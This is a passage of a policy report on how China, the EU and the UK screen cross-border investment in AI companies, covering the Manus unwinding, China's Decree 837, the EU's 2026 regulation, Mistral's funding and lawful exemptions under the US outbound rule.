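On January 8, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) states that the purchase had closed in December and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations before China ordered the reversal. Some early coverage described the purchase as still awaiting government approval, but the shares were later bought back from Meta, which supports O'Melveny's account.

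In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. Other outlets described this as an exit ban on two co-founders, but the *Journal* called it guidance. The Ministry of Commerce said on April 2 that it was unaware of the matter. The difference between guidance and a ban may have mattered little to the two men, since people who ignore such advice risk a formal ban.

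On April 27, the NDRC announced in a one-line notice that the review office had decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to cancel the deal (English version from Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The notice did not name Meta or explain the danger. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

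### Separating the two companies

Because Meta had already shared tools and data with Manus, canceling the purchase meant separating the companies' systems as well as returning shares. By June, Meta had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems and barred its own employees from using Manus for work, according to *Meta Has Unwinded $2Bn Manus Acquisition* (Ranasinghe, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of an internal memo. In the memo, Meta told employees to move their current projects onto its own systems and start nothing new on Manus.

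On August 11 Manus announced that it would soon operate independently again and would delete data that certain users had generated on or after December 29, the day of the sale, to satisfy "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). Affected users could copy their data until the deletion on August 23 and 24. Manus formally resumed independent operation on September 1, under its original founders.

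These steps separated the companies' systems, accounts and shares, but they could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned about the design of Manus during the months the two companies worked together. It is unclear whether Meta kept any code or technical documents. China acted within four months of the announcement, far sooner than the United States did in the Jupiter case, but the order may still have come too late to keep the know-how from Meta.

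After losing Manus, Meta stepped up its own development of AI agents and released an app called Muse, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

### Who owns Manus now

Manus's earlier Chinese backers bought the company back from Meta. The technology company Tencent, the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm), and other former main shareholders paid $2 billion for the shares, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Benchmark did not take part, according to Bi's *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

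The table shows the company's price at its sales and funding rounds. The figures up to April 2025 come from *腾讯洽购Manus* (Lin, 2026), a *Southern Metropolis Daily* report that draws on a Chinese company database. Most later figures are press estimates.

| Date | Main investors or buyers | Reported value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | ZhenFund | $14 million |
| August 2023 | ZhenFund | $50 million |
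| December 2024 | HSG, Tencent, ZhenFund | $85 million |
| April 2025 | Benchmark, with earlier backers | Nearly $500 million |
| December 2025 | Meta | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| August 2026 | Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and others | $2 billion |
| October 2026 | Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, with earlier backers | About $4 billion |

Tencent is probably the largest shareholder. The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported in August that Tencent would be the largest, and a source told Lin in July that it would remain a minority owner without control. The October round raised more than $500 million, which at the reported valuation would buy between 11 and 13 percent of the company. Boyu and IDG led that round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. Neither a full list of shareholders nor the size of the founders' current stake is public. Xiao held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

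If Meta bought and sold Manus at $2 billion, it recovered its money but gained nothing from the company's growth. The *Financial Times* reported that Manus's annualized revenue had risen from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million in July. The Chinese buyers paid the old price, and two months later new investors valued the company at twice as much. A source in Yang's report said that regulators had directed the change of shareholders and private investors had supplied the money for Meta's exit. If that account is right, the price was probably not freely negotiated, and the order transferred a large gain from an American company to Chinese investors.

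Manus is becoming a Chinese company again, at least in practice. In June it was considering reorganizing as a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), but the *Financial Times* reported in July that it would stay in Singapore. When it announced the October round, it also advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and it is building a team for a Chinese product that will work with Chinese models, according to Zhang, in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*. On November 30 Xiao set up another Beijing company, which he owns outright. Its registered capital is only 1,000 yuan, so it may be preparation for the reorganization or something unrelated.

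### The competing legal explanations

China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment within China, but Meta is an American company and Manus was registered and managed in Singapore. The Chinese government never explained how the law applied to the purchase, and lawyers have offered different explanations.

The foreign investment review law is the only one officials are known to have applied. The Chambers analysis bases its explanation on two words. The law covers investments that foreigners make "indirectly", and the decision refers to the Manus "project" without mentioning shares in any particular company. On this reading, officials treated Manus as a single project that started in Beijing and kept its product, technology and team when it moved, so Meta's purchase gave a foreigner indirect control of something still partly Chinese.

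This reading fits the wording of the decision, but the decision doesn't identify which people, code or assets were still in China when Meta took over. If Chinese origin alone is enough, a company could remain Chinese for this purpose even after leaving China completely. If some current activity in China is required, nobody outside the government knows how much.

Zhou gives more weight to technology export law. He thinks officials were probably worried about the transfer of algorithms and system designs developed largely in China, and that some of this technology may have required an export license. But China's list of controlled technologies doesn't cover AI in general. The entry that the Chambers analysis identifies as relevant covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and interactive AI interfaces only when they are designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages. Manus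 sold a general agent to users abroad, so it isn't obvious that the entry covers its technology.

A third explanation is that the real offense was the original move to Singapore. If the Beijing company contributed intellectual property or shares to the Singapore one, it may have needed approval under the outbound investment rules of the time. State television's commentary supports this explanation, saying that the government was forbidding companies to go abroad by "bathing", a reference to washing off a Chinese identity. According to China Money Network, Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, similarly sees the case as a signal that Beijing won't tolerate companies that get around its rules. But officials listed outbound investment only as a subject to examine and never announced a violation.

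Founders would draw different lessons from each explanation. If the government objected to the export of technology, a company could apply for a license or rebuild the sensitive parts abroad. If it objected to the unapproved move, the next company could ask for approval first. If it objected to an American technology giant buying a leading Chinese project, no application would have saved the deal. The last explanation seems the most likely, because the government canceled the sale and then accepted Chinese owners for a company that reportedly still operated from Singapore.

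### Enforcing the order outside China

China's order had no automatic effect on shares in a Singapore company, so China needed Meta and Manus to cooperate. In the Jupiter case, an American court could appoint a receiver because the company was in California.

The Chinese government had several ways to encourage the parties to reverse the sale. Xiao and his co-founders are Chinese, and two executives were reportedly in China when officials advised them to stay. The government also had power over the Beijing company and the early investors whose help Meta needed to sell the shares. Tencent would have found it hard to ignore a request to join the buyback because regulators supervise many of its businesses.

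Manus had gone a long way toward leaving China but still had ties there. A company without those ties would be harder to control. If its founders had settled abroad with their families, closed the Chinese subsidiary and raised money only from foreign funds, an order from the NDRC might do little more than close the Chinese market to them.

### The outbound regulations

Premier Li Qiang signed the *State Council Regulations on Outbound Investment*, known as Decree 837, on May 5, 2026, eight days after the Manus decision. The government had put the regulations on its 2025 legislative agenda and spent more than a year drafting them, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Work on them therefore began before Meta's purchase, though officials could still have changed the text in response to it.

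Ministry rules from 2014 and 2017 already required Chinese companies to register or seek approval for many investments abroad. Decree 837 keeps that system but ranks above those rules because it is a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet. *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (Lan, Wang and Xie, 2026), published by the Beijing law firm Han Kun, compares the decree with the earlier rules. It finds that the main changes are to who counts as an investor and what may cross the border, along with the creation of a separate security review.

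The decree covers companies, other organizations and individual residents in China. They make an outbound investment when they contribute assets, shares, loans or guarantees and get ownership, control, management rights or similar interests abroad. Reinvesting assets they already hold abroad also counts. The older rules dealt mainly with companies, so a founder who personally set up a Cayman Islands holding company could more easily fall outside them.

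Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments that affect or may affect national security, and of the later "transfer or disposal" of the assets. Officials could therefore review a sale like the one to Meta directly under the outbound rules, without having to describe an American purchase in Singapore as a foreign investment in China.

Article 13 bars investors from sending abroad any goods, technology, services or related data that China prohibits from export, and requires them to get permission for anything that it restricts. They also may not transfer the same technology by posting engineers abroad, arranging for people to work there, giving remote guidance or organizing training. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) explains that earlier controls focused on formal transfers, such as licenses and assignments of intellectual property, and largely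 did not address engineers relocating.

The article is narrower than some descriptions suggest. It forbids the movement of people only as a means of transferring technology that China already controls. An engineer who can train a general language model may have a great deal of commercially valuable knowledge without knowing anything on the export list. The security review is not limited to controlled technology, which makes it the more powerful tool for AI.

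### Penalties and countermeasures

An investor that fails to seek a required approval or make a required filing faces a fine of 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the investment, loses any illegal gains and has to correct the violation. If it doesn't correct it, the fine rises to between 0.5 and 1 percent and officials order it to stop and sell the investment. The responsible managers each pay a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan, or up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) if the investment was of a prohibited kind and the company ignored an order to stop. Officials can also ban the investor from investing abroad for one to three years.

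These fines are much smaller than the American ones. On a $100 million investment, the maximum Chinese fine for violating the approval rules would be $1 million, while the US Treasury could fine an American fund $200 million for an illegal investment of the same size. Confiscation and forced sale are the more serious penalties because they can take away the whole profit. The decree sets no amount for fines on people who defy a security review.

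The decree also lets the government respond to foreign restrictions. China may add people and organizations to a countermeasures list if they helped write, adopt or carry out a foreign measure that discriminates against Chinese investment. It may also restrict trade, investment and travel by foreigners who violate market principles by breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies.

Under these provisions, if an American fund backs out of a Chinese AI company because the US outbound rule forbids the investment, Chinese officials could argue that the fund helped carry out a discriminatory measure. The fund would reply that obeying its own country's law is not discrimination. The text leaves the decision to officials, so the threat may be useful to them even if they seldom carry it out. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from the newsletter Tracking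 People's Daily, describes the decree as a serious addition to Beijing's tools for economic security and coercion.

### A founder who wants to leave

Suppose Mei, who lives in Hangzhou, owns most of a laboratory that trains language models. She wants to move it to Singapore with 25 of its 40 engineers, raise $100 million from an American fund, and perhaps sell the company later. The table shows how the Chinese rules apply to each step.

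| What Mei does | Main Chinese rule | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up a Singapore company and transfers her Hangzhou shares to it | Decree 837's coverage of resident individuals | Counts as an outbound investment; the procedure depends on rules for individuals |
| Copies the model weights, code and training data to Singapore | Article 13, with export and data laws | Needs permission if any of the material is under control |
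| Sends 25 engineers | Article 13 | Needs permission if their work would transfer controlled technology |
| Sells the American fund 15 percent and a board seat | Inbound Measures | Filing required if the fund gains control over a business with substantial Chinese operations |
| Sells the Singapore company to an American giant | Article 15 security review | Officials can examine the sale and cancel it |

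Mei probably couldn't make these steps look harmless by taking them a year apart. Morrison Foerster reads the decree as allowing officials to treat a series of steps as one arrangement, and advises companies to keep records of who developed their technology and where.

She might instead invest only after she had emigrated and stopped being a resident. The rules would then be harder to apply to her own purchase of shares, but the laboratory in Hangzhou would still be a Chinese investor when it contributed code or staff. Mayer Brown (2026) also warns that officials may assert jurisdiction if founders need to be in China, even if they don't live there permanently. If Mei had to fly back every month to supervise the remaining 15 engineers, she would have a weak case against jurisdiction.

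Engineers can leave more easily, because Decree 837 is poorly suited to stopping ordinary resignations. It forbids companies to organize the movement of people in order to transfer controlled technology. If an engineer resigns, looks for work alone and joins a Singapore laboratory six months later, there may be no outbound investment. Officials could still use other laws, including trade secret law and limits on travel.

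Much of Mei's position depends on rules that the decree left for later. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce have to write the measures for individuals, and the security review needs filing thresholds, deadlines and standards. None of these existed when Morrison Foerster described the decree on June 4. *从「出海经营」到「全球治理」* (2026), a guide published in August by the law firm Zhong Lun, still relies on the decree itself to describe the coverage of individuals and the three-year bans. Until detailed rules apply, a cautious founder has to ask officials informally and may take an unclear answer as a refusal.

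China may still review deals that closed earlier. Because the decree covers the later disposal of foreign assets, a founder who moved abroad in 2023 could face a review when she sells in 2027. Morrison Foerster also says China might investigate old restructurings, as CFIUS did with closed deals around its 2018 reform.

### The case for stopping founders and the cost of it

The Chambers analysis defends the Manus decision as industrial protection. It argues that Chinese start-ups benefit from local engineers, data, infrastructure and cheap electricity. If large American companies can buy each promising start-up as soon as it succeeds, China pays for the early development and loses the mature business. The buyer might even close the start-up to remove a competitor. Nanyang Technological University's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) reports a similar view from Dylan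 Loh, a political scientist at the Singapore university, who says Beijing wanted to signal that it would stop talent, data and capital from leaving priority industries.

China's controls could lead founders and investors to put less into Chinese companies. Early investors accept many failures because an occasional sale covers the losses, so forbidding the most lucrative sales lowers the expected return on every start-up. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would chill the Chinese AI sector.

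Manus itself doesn't support this, since it raised more than $500 million within six months of the decision, at twice the price its Chinese backers had just paid. But Manus is unusual because it already had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and investors could reasonably assume that the government wanted it to succeed. A founder with a prototype and no customers has neither advantage, and may find it safer to leave China before starting the company. Leaving is also easiest then under Decree 837, because there is no Chinese laboratory to move and little technology for officials to claim.

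## How the European Union and the United Kingdom screen AI investment

Each of the EU's 27 member states decides whether to allow a foreign investment in its own territory. The other states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can comment on a deal but can't overrule the decision. The American president and China's review office can forbid a foreign investment on security grounds, but no EU institution has that power.

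### From the 2019 framework to the 2026 regulation

Regulation 2019/452 gave governments a formal way to share information about foreign investments and warn one another of risks. A state that was screening a deal had to give "due consideration" to comments from the Commission and the other states, but no state had to screen. JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* counts 14 states without a screening law when the regulation entered into force in April 2019. A buyer who expected a refusal in one country could buy a similar company in another and operate throughout the single market from there. By early 2026, only Cyprus had no screening law in force.

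The 2019 regulation also covered only direct investments from outside the EU. If an American fund bought a stake in a Paris company through its Luxembourg subsidiary, the EU framework might not apply, although many national laws would.

In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the earlier screening rules, and the Parliament and the member states approved it in May and June 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on June 26 and entered into force on July 16. It requires every member state to have a screening law and covers investments that foreigners make through subsidiaries in the EU.

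Most of the new regulation applies only from January 17, 2028, because member states have 18 months to meet its minimum requirements, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). Until then, national law alone determines whether an investor in an AI company must ask permission.

### Which AI companies every state must cover

From 2028, a foreign investor will need authorization before completing an investment in a company that researches or develops certain AI technologies. The regulation defines them with terms from the EU's AI Act of 2024, and they fall into two groups:

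- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defense applications;
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or AI systems based on them.

A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. The American outbound investment rule now in force uses the same number as its threshold for a ban, while in the EU a foreign investor only has to seek approval before investing when a model exceeds it.

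The definition clearly covers frontier developers, but it may also cover many other companies. A five-person start-up that builds a legal assistant on Anthropic's Claude is developing an AI system based on a model that probably has systemic risk, so on a literal reading its foreign investors would also need authorization. The current American outbound rule does not cover such applications. The limits of the defense group are also hard to define, since a good general model can help an army write software or sort intelligence reports without any special training. National guidance will have to specify what each group covers.

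The duty is also limited to investments that give the investor effective participation in the company's management or control, so buying shares purely as a financial investment doesn't count. It doesn't apply when a foreign company sets up a new business of its own. For example, an American developer could open a Paris laboratory and hire French researchers without authorization, unless France chose to require it.

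### Thresholds in France, Germany and Italy

National laws differ in how large a stake must be to trigger screening and in how they define AI. The table shows the main rules that applied in 2025 to investors from outside the EU.

| Country | Stake that requires a filing | AI that the law covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | More than 25 percent of votes, or 10 percent if the company is listed; control in any case | AI research intended for use in sensitive activities such as defense or essential services |
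| Germany | 20 percent of votes | AI products that someone could use for automated cyberattacks, impersonation to spread disinformation, or certain kinds of surveillance |
| Italy | 10 percent, if the investment is worth at least €1 million | AI among other strategic technologies |

The German definition is the most specific, but it may cover more than its drafters expected. The government wrote it in 2021, before general chatbots were common, and a modern language model can impersonate people and help with hacking even if its developer did not intend it to. German law can also cover a stake below 20 percent if board seats, vetoes or information rights give the investor equivalent influence.

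The French, German and Italian governments can all approve a deal with conditions. The French economy minister can require a buyer to keep research and know-how in France, change how the company is governed, or sell part of the business. The German economy ministry can negotiate a binding contract. Italy's "golden power" law goes further by letting the government veto a strategic company's own decision to transfer technology or move its headquarters abroad, so a company like Manus would have needed permission to leave Italy.

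The new regulation lists conditions that states may impose, including changes to the investor's voting rights, limits on its access to sensitive technology and a duty to keep certain data in the EU. A state may prohibit a deal only if no milder measure would address the risk. The parties must be able to challenge the decision in court, unlike in China.

### An American fund buys 15 percent of a Paris developer

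Suppose a private American fund wants to buy 15 percent of Garance, an imaginary unlisted developer in Paris. Garance has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, sells it to the French armed forces among others, and has a subsidiary in Munich. The fund would get a board seat and a veto over the annual budget.

Under the French rules in the table, the fund probably wouldn't have to file. Its stake is below 25 percent, and its power to veto a budget is unlikely to amount to control because it can't write the budget itself. The board seat could bring the deal before CFIUS in the United States, but it doesn't affect the French threshold. If Garance were listed on the Paris stock exchange, the same 15 percent stake would require a filing.

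The answer should change in 2028, because a board seat and a budget veto probably give the fund effective participation in management, and Garance's model is over the systemic-risk threshold. France might try to keep its 25 percent threshold, because the regulation's preamble says that states can set voting thresholds. But the article that requires authorization contains no such threshold, and a preamble can't override it. It would be safer for France to add a test based on the investor's rights.

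If the fund files and France opens an in-depth investigation, the review could proceed as follows. The table assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody asks for more information.

| Days after filing | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 45 | France finishes its initial review, opens an investigation and notifies the Commission and other states, because Garance has a German subsidiary |
| 60 | Deadline for Germany to announce that it will comment |
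| 65 | Deadline for Germany's comments, and for the Commission to announce an opinion |
| 75 | Deadline for the Commission's opinion |
| After 75 | France decides |

Germany might worry that the fund could learn about work Garance does for German customers. The Commission might propose keeping the fund's director away from the model weights. If either asks for a meeting, France has to hold one with them. France then makes its own decision and, within seven days of it taking effect, has to explain how far it followed their advice and why it disagreed with the rest.

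If France cleared the deal in its initial review, it normally wouldn't have to notify the others. The regulation requires automatic notification only for riskier investors, such as those controlled by a foreign government. An Abu Dhabi state fund buying the same stake would fall into that group, and France would have to notify the others within 15 days of the filing. Other states and the Commission can raise concerns until 15 months after a deal closes, even if they weren't notified.

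### Europe's outbound recommendation

On January 15, 2025, two weeks after the American outbound program took effect, the Commission recommended that member states review deals in chips, AI and quantum technology that their companies and investors make outside the EU. It asked them to cover acquisitions, transfers of assets, joint ventures, new foreign subsidiaries and venture capital, including deals going back to the start of 2021. States were to send a progress report by July 2025 and a full report by June 30, 2026.

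The Commission wanted to find out whether such investments were a problem. European governments did not systematically collect information about them, so nobody could tell how much European money or know-how was helping foreign armed forces. However, a recommendation isn't binding, and a state with no legal power to demand information from investors can report only what they volunteer or what is already public. The states report to the Commission, and the recommendation does not oblige them to publish their findings.

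The EU has no binding restriction on outbound investment in force. The 2026 regulation covers only investments in companies established in the EU. Unless Dutch law or sanctions forbid it, a Dutch venture fund can therefore buy shares in a Chinese AI developer that an American fund would have to refuse.

### The British law and its AI category

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, after the country had left the EU. If a company works in one of 17 sensitive areas, buyers must get approval before their shares or votes in it pass 25 percent, pass 50 percent, or reach 75 percent, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms*. A deal completed without this approval is void. The law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

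The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or "call it in" for a fuller review, which can take another 45 working days or longer if the parties agree. As White & Case's *UK FDI* explains, it can also call in, for up to five years after closing, deals that nobody had to notify. These include stakes below 25 percent that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, and purchases of assets such as intellectual property. The American fund in the Garance example would not have to notify a 15 percent stake in a London developer, but the government could still review it.

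AI is one of the 17 areas, but the 2021 definition covers only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A company that trains a general language model has to decide whether its work fits one of these purposes, while an ordinary company that adapts bought-in software to detect fraud may be covered.

In July 2025 the UK government proposed changing its AI category to remove companies that use off-the-shelf AI internally and add those whose development work creates or improves AI capabilities. Lawyers and businesses replied that the draft was still too broad. Some wanted a threshold based on computing power, and some suggested limiting the provision on testing to sensitive work such as safety and security tests of frontier models. In its response of March 12, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification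 of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the government promised to exclude companies that use licensed AI or test it as part of routine business, and to focus the category on companies that create or modify AI systems. The promised changes don't include a computing threshold.

The reform would remove doubt about whether the law covers frontier developers, but it would mainly relieve companies that only use AI. It may not reduce the government's workload much. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports an official estimate that the changes across all sectors would lead to between 35 more and 10 fewer notifications a year. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the government planned to introduce the necessary legislation in Parliament later in 2026.

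The UK government also rejected a parliamentary committee's call to fast-track accredited "allied" capital, according to Paul Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*. An American or Japanese fund therefore has no UK equivalent of the Known Investor Program that the US Treasury is testing.

### British figures for AI

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), nearly four times as many as CFIUS handled in 2025. It called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and only one prohibited a deal.

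The UK reviews some AI deals. In the year to March 2025, AI ranked fifth among sectors for call-ins, behind defense, military and dual-use technology, advanced materials and energy, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report on the UK national security*. Advanced materials accounted for 27 percent of the 56 call-ins, so AI accounted for at most about 15. The following year's call-ins covered every sector except synthetic biology, so at least one involved AI, but Clifford Chance does not list AI among the sectors connected with that year's nine orders.

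Chinese buyers fare better in the United Kingdom than in the American cases. They were involved in 30 percent of call-ins in the latest year, or about 18 deals. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that they were involved in 32 percent of the 44 called-in deals that the government cleared without conditions, or about 14, and in three of the nine final orders. The figures do not separate purchases of AI companies from other Chinese purchases, and some of the decisions concern deals called in the year before.

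In July 2022, the British government stopped a Beijing company from licensing a vision sensor developed at the University of Manchester. This is the closest thing to a British prohibition in AI. The sensor processes images on the chip itself, which is useful for robots and drones. The case shows that the law can cover a technology license even when no shares are sold, but it did not involve a company that trains general-purpose models.

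### How foreign money entered Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known independent European developer of large general-purpose models. American venture firms led its first three large funding rounds.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | About €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, part of it debt | General Catalyst (US) |
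| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |

France has not announced a screening decision on any of these rounds, and most of the investors probably didn't need one. At the reported valuation of about $2 billion, the investors in the December 2023 round together bought roughly a fifth of the company, and those in the June 2024 round bought about a tenth, so a new investor in either round would have stayed below France's 25 percent threshold.

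ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral and received a seat on its strategic committee. ASML is Dutch, so it isn't a foreign investor under the EU regulation. The investment gave Mistral a large European shareholder, but the American firms kept their stakes.

Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024 as part of a deal to distribute Mistral's models through Microsoft's cloud service. That money would have bought about a quarter of 1 percent of Mistral at its June valuation of €5.8 billion. The British competition authority examined the partnership under merger law and concluded that it didn't give Microsoft material influence over Mistral.

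In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral announced a joint project to build a large AI data center campus near Paris. The authorization that the EU will require from 2028 does not cover a new venture of this kind, even if it gives MGX some influence over Mistral.

Governments that screen investors one at a time can also overlook their combined stake. Several American funds could together own a large part of a developer without any of them crossing a threshold. The new regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission issue an opinion on two or more investments in the same company that together create a risk, though that opinion would not bind France either.

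### Why Europe has not blocked a frontier investment

No European government is publicly known to have blocked a foreign investment in a frontier AI developer. For Britain, this is fairly strong evidence that the government hasn't blocked one, because it must publish a notice of every final order, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). France does not normally publish its decisions on individual companies, so it could have privately imposed conditions or discouraged an investor.

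One reason is that Europe has had very few frontier developers for foreigners to buy. Google bought the most important, DeepMind of London, in 2014, seven years before Parliament passed the British screening law. Foreigners have since bought smaller companies without any government publicly refusing the sale. The American chip designer AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that trained language models, for about $665 million in 2024. Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, that same year.

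Governments that can block foreign investment still have a reason to be lenient, because AI developers need capital. Mistral's €1.7 billion round was the largest in the table, but OpenAI's round of early 2026 was about 60 times as large. If France had turned away the American firms in 2023, when Mistral had no product to sell, European investors might not have replaced them on similar terms. This argument weakens as Mistral finds European backers like ASML, and it applies much less to a full takeover, which would give a foreign company control of France's leading developer.

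Deterrence probably matters for takeovers. In 2020 France refused to let the American company Teledyne buy Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment, so a large American technology company could not assume that its nationality would protect a bid for Mistral. A Chinese buyer would have even less reason to try. But deterrence is a poor explanation for the minority investments, because American firms made them in successive funding rounds. French law did not restrict most of those stakes, and the government had good reason to want the money.

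## How money and skills move outside the reviews

An investor can lawfully avoid screening by choosing a type of deal the law doesn't cover. Most examples here involve American money and Chinese developers, because the US outbound rule has a long list of exceptions. Relocating a company, as Manus did when it moved to Singapore, has become riskier since China added a security review and personal liability. *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, written by Freshfields lawyers for Law360, discusses these changes.

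### Shares on a stock exchange

The Chinese developer Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and raised about $560 million. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, listed there the next day and raised about $620 million. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so the outbound rule barred Americans from buying a private stake in it. Once its shares were trading, Americans could buy them through a broker.

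The U.S. Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, a section of Part 850, exempts investments in any security that trades on an exchange or over the counter in any country. The buyer loses the exemption if it gets a right, such as appointing a director, that goes beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. The section also exempts investments in index funds and mutual funds registered in the United States.

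Buying existing shares puts no money into the company, because the cash goes to the seller. It can still help the company by raising the share price. If a company worth $40 billion issues new shares equal to 5 percent of its stock, it raises $2 billion. If American demand has pushed the price up by 10 percent, the same number of shares raises $2.2 billion.

New shares bring cash directly to the company, and the rule treats them differently depending on when the company sells them. In 2024 the US Treasury turned down a request to exempt subscriptions to a company's first public offering, so an American fund that orders shares before trading starts takes a legal risk. Later offerings are safer because, according to Skadden, guidance from December 2025 lets Americans buy new shares of the same class as those already trading, as well as notes that convert only into listed shares. So Z.ai or MiniMax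 could raise American money in a second public offering, even though a private sale to the same investors might be illegal.

The same guidance broadened the exemption. Chinese rules give fairly small shareholders the right to propose directors. The Treasury used to treat that right as going beyond normal minority protections, but now accepts it if similar shareholders generally have it.

The October 2026 proposal keeps the exemption for listed shares, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026). But the COINS Act could narrow that exemption for some companies through sanctions. Skadden reports that the Treasury must consider whether companies on the Entity List and the Pentagon's list belong on a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose listed securities Americans are barred from buying.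 Z.ai would be an obvious candidate for that separate list.

American banks may also get more freedom to help Chinese developers go public. Law firms disagree about the present rule. Sidley (2026) says underwriting is exempt only if the bank acquires no shares, while Skadden says a bank may hold them temporarily. The COINS Act would settle the disagreement by exempting temporary holdings, as Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates the U.S* (2026) explains.

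### Passive stakes in funds

Pension funds and university endowments usually invest in start-ups as limited partners in venture funds, supplying money and leaving the decisions to a manager. An American fund must obey the outbound rule, but an American partner's commitment to a foreign fund is exempt if it is no more than $2 million. A larger commitment is also exempt if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use that partner's money for deals the rule would ban or make reportable.

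The final rule requires that promise only for the American partner's share, so the fund can still invest in Chinese AI. Suppose a Singapore fund raises $400 million from an American pension fund and $600 million from other investors, then uses $100 million of the other investors' money to buy into a Shanghai developer. The pension fund gets no profit from that deal, but its $400 million helps pay for the rest of the portfolio, which frees the other investors' money for Shanghai. One commenter had warned the US Treasury that the exemption would be a loophole unless the promise covered all of the fund's capital.

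The rules also exempt binding commitments that Americans made to funds before January 2, 2025, so a fund can still call for that money and invest it in Chinese AI. HSG, one of Manus's backers, reportedly raised about $9 billion in 2022, and American institutions had long been among its investors. The exemption could cover any of their money that HSG has not yet called.

Inside BCI reports that the proposal would move the cut-off to the date the final rule takes effect, which would protect more commitments. The wording of the COINS Act could have protected fewer. Sidley says that, read literally, the act would require a foreign fund to promise to keep American money out of every Chinese company, even a furniture maker, though the firm suspects this may be a drafting error. The Treasury seems to have taken the narrower reading, since Inside BCI describes the promise in the draft as applying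 only to prohibited deals.

Pooled money can reach American companies too. Chinese investors reportedly bought into SpaceX through offshore vehicles, which shows how hard such money can be to trace. Even when it can be traced, a passive foreign partner is usually outside CFIUS's powers.

### Loans and convertible notes

The outbound rule leaves ordinary loans alone but normally counts a convertible note, which the holder can exchange for shares, as an investment.

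Lenders can take shares as security without making the loan an investment. If the borrower defaults and an American lender seizes the shares, the rule covers the seizure only if the lender knew, both when it made the loan and when it seized the shares, that they were shares in a company subject to the rule. The US Treasury treats owning shares differently from holding them as security because an owner has a reason to help the company succeed.

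The December 2025 guidance makes convertible notes much more useful to listed companies. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, raised about $3.2 billion from convertible notes in September 2025 and planned to spend most of it on cloud infrastructure. Under the guidance, Americans may buy notes like these if the notes convert only into listed shares and carry no special rights.

The 2026 proposal leaves bank lending exempt, as the COINS Act requires, but few developers can borrow billions of dollars. Alibaba can repay its debts from its profitable businesses, while a young laboratory with heavy losses would have trouble borrowing at a reasonable rate.

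### Computing contracts and cloud credit

A developer spends much of its investors' money on computing, so a cloud company that supplies computing on credit can meet much the same need as an investor. The outbound rule does not normally cover such a supply contract, because the cloud company gets no shares.

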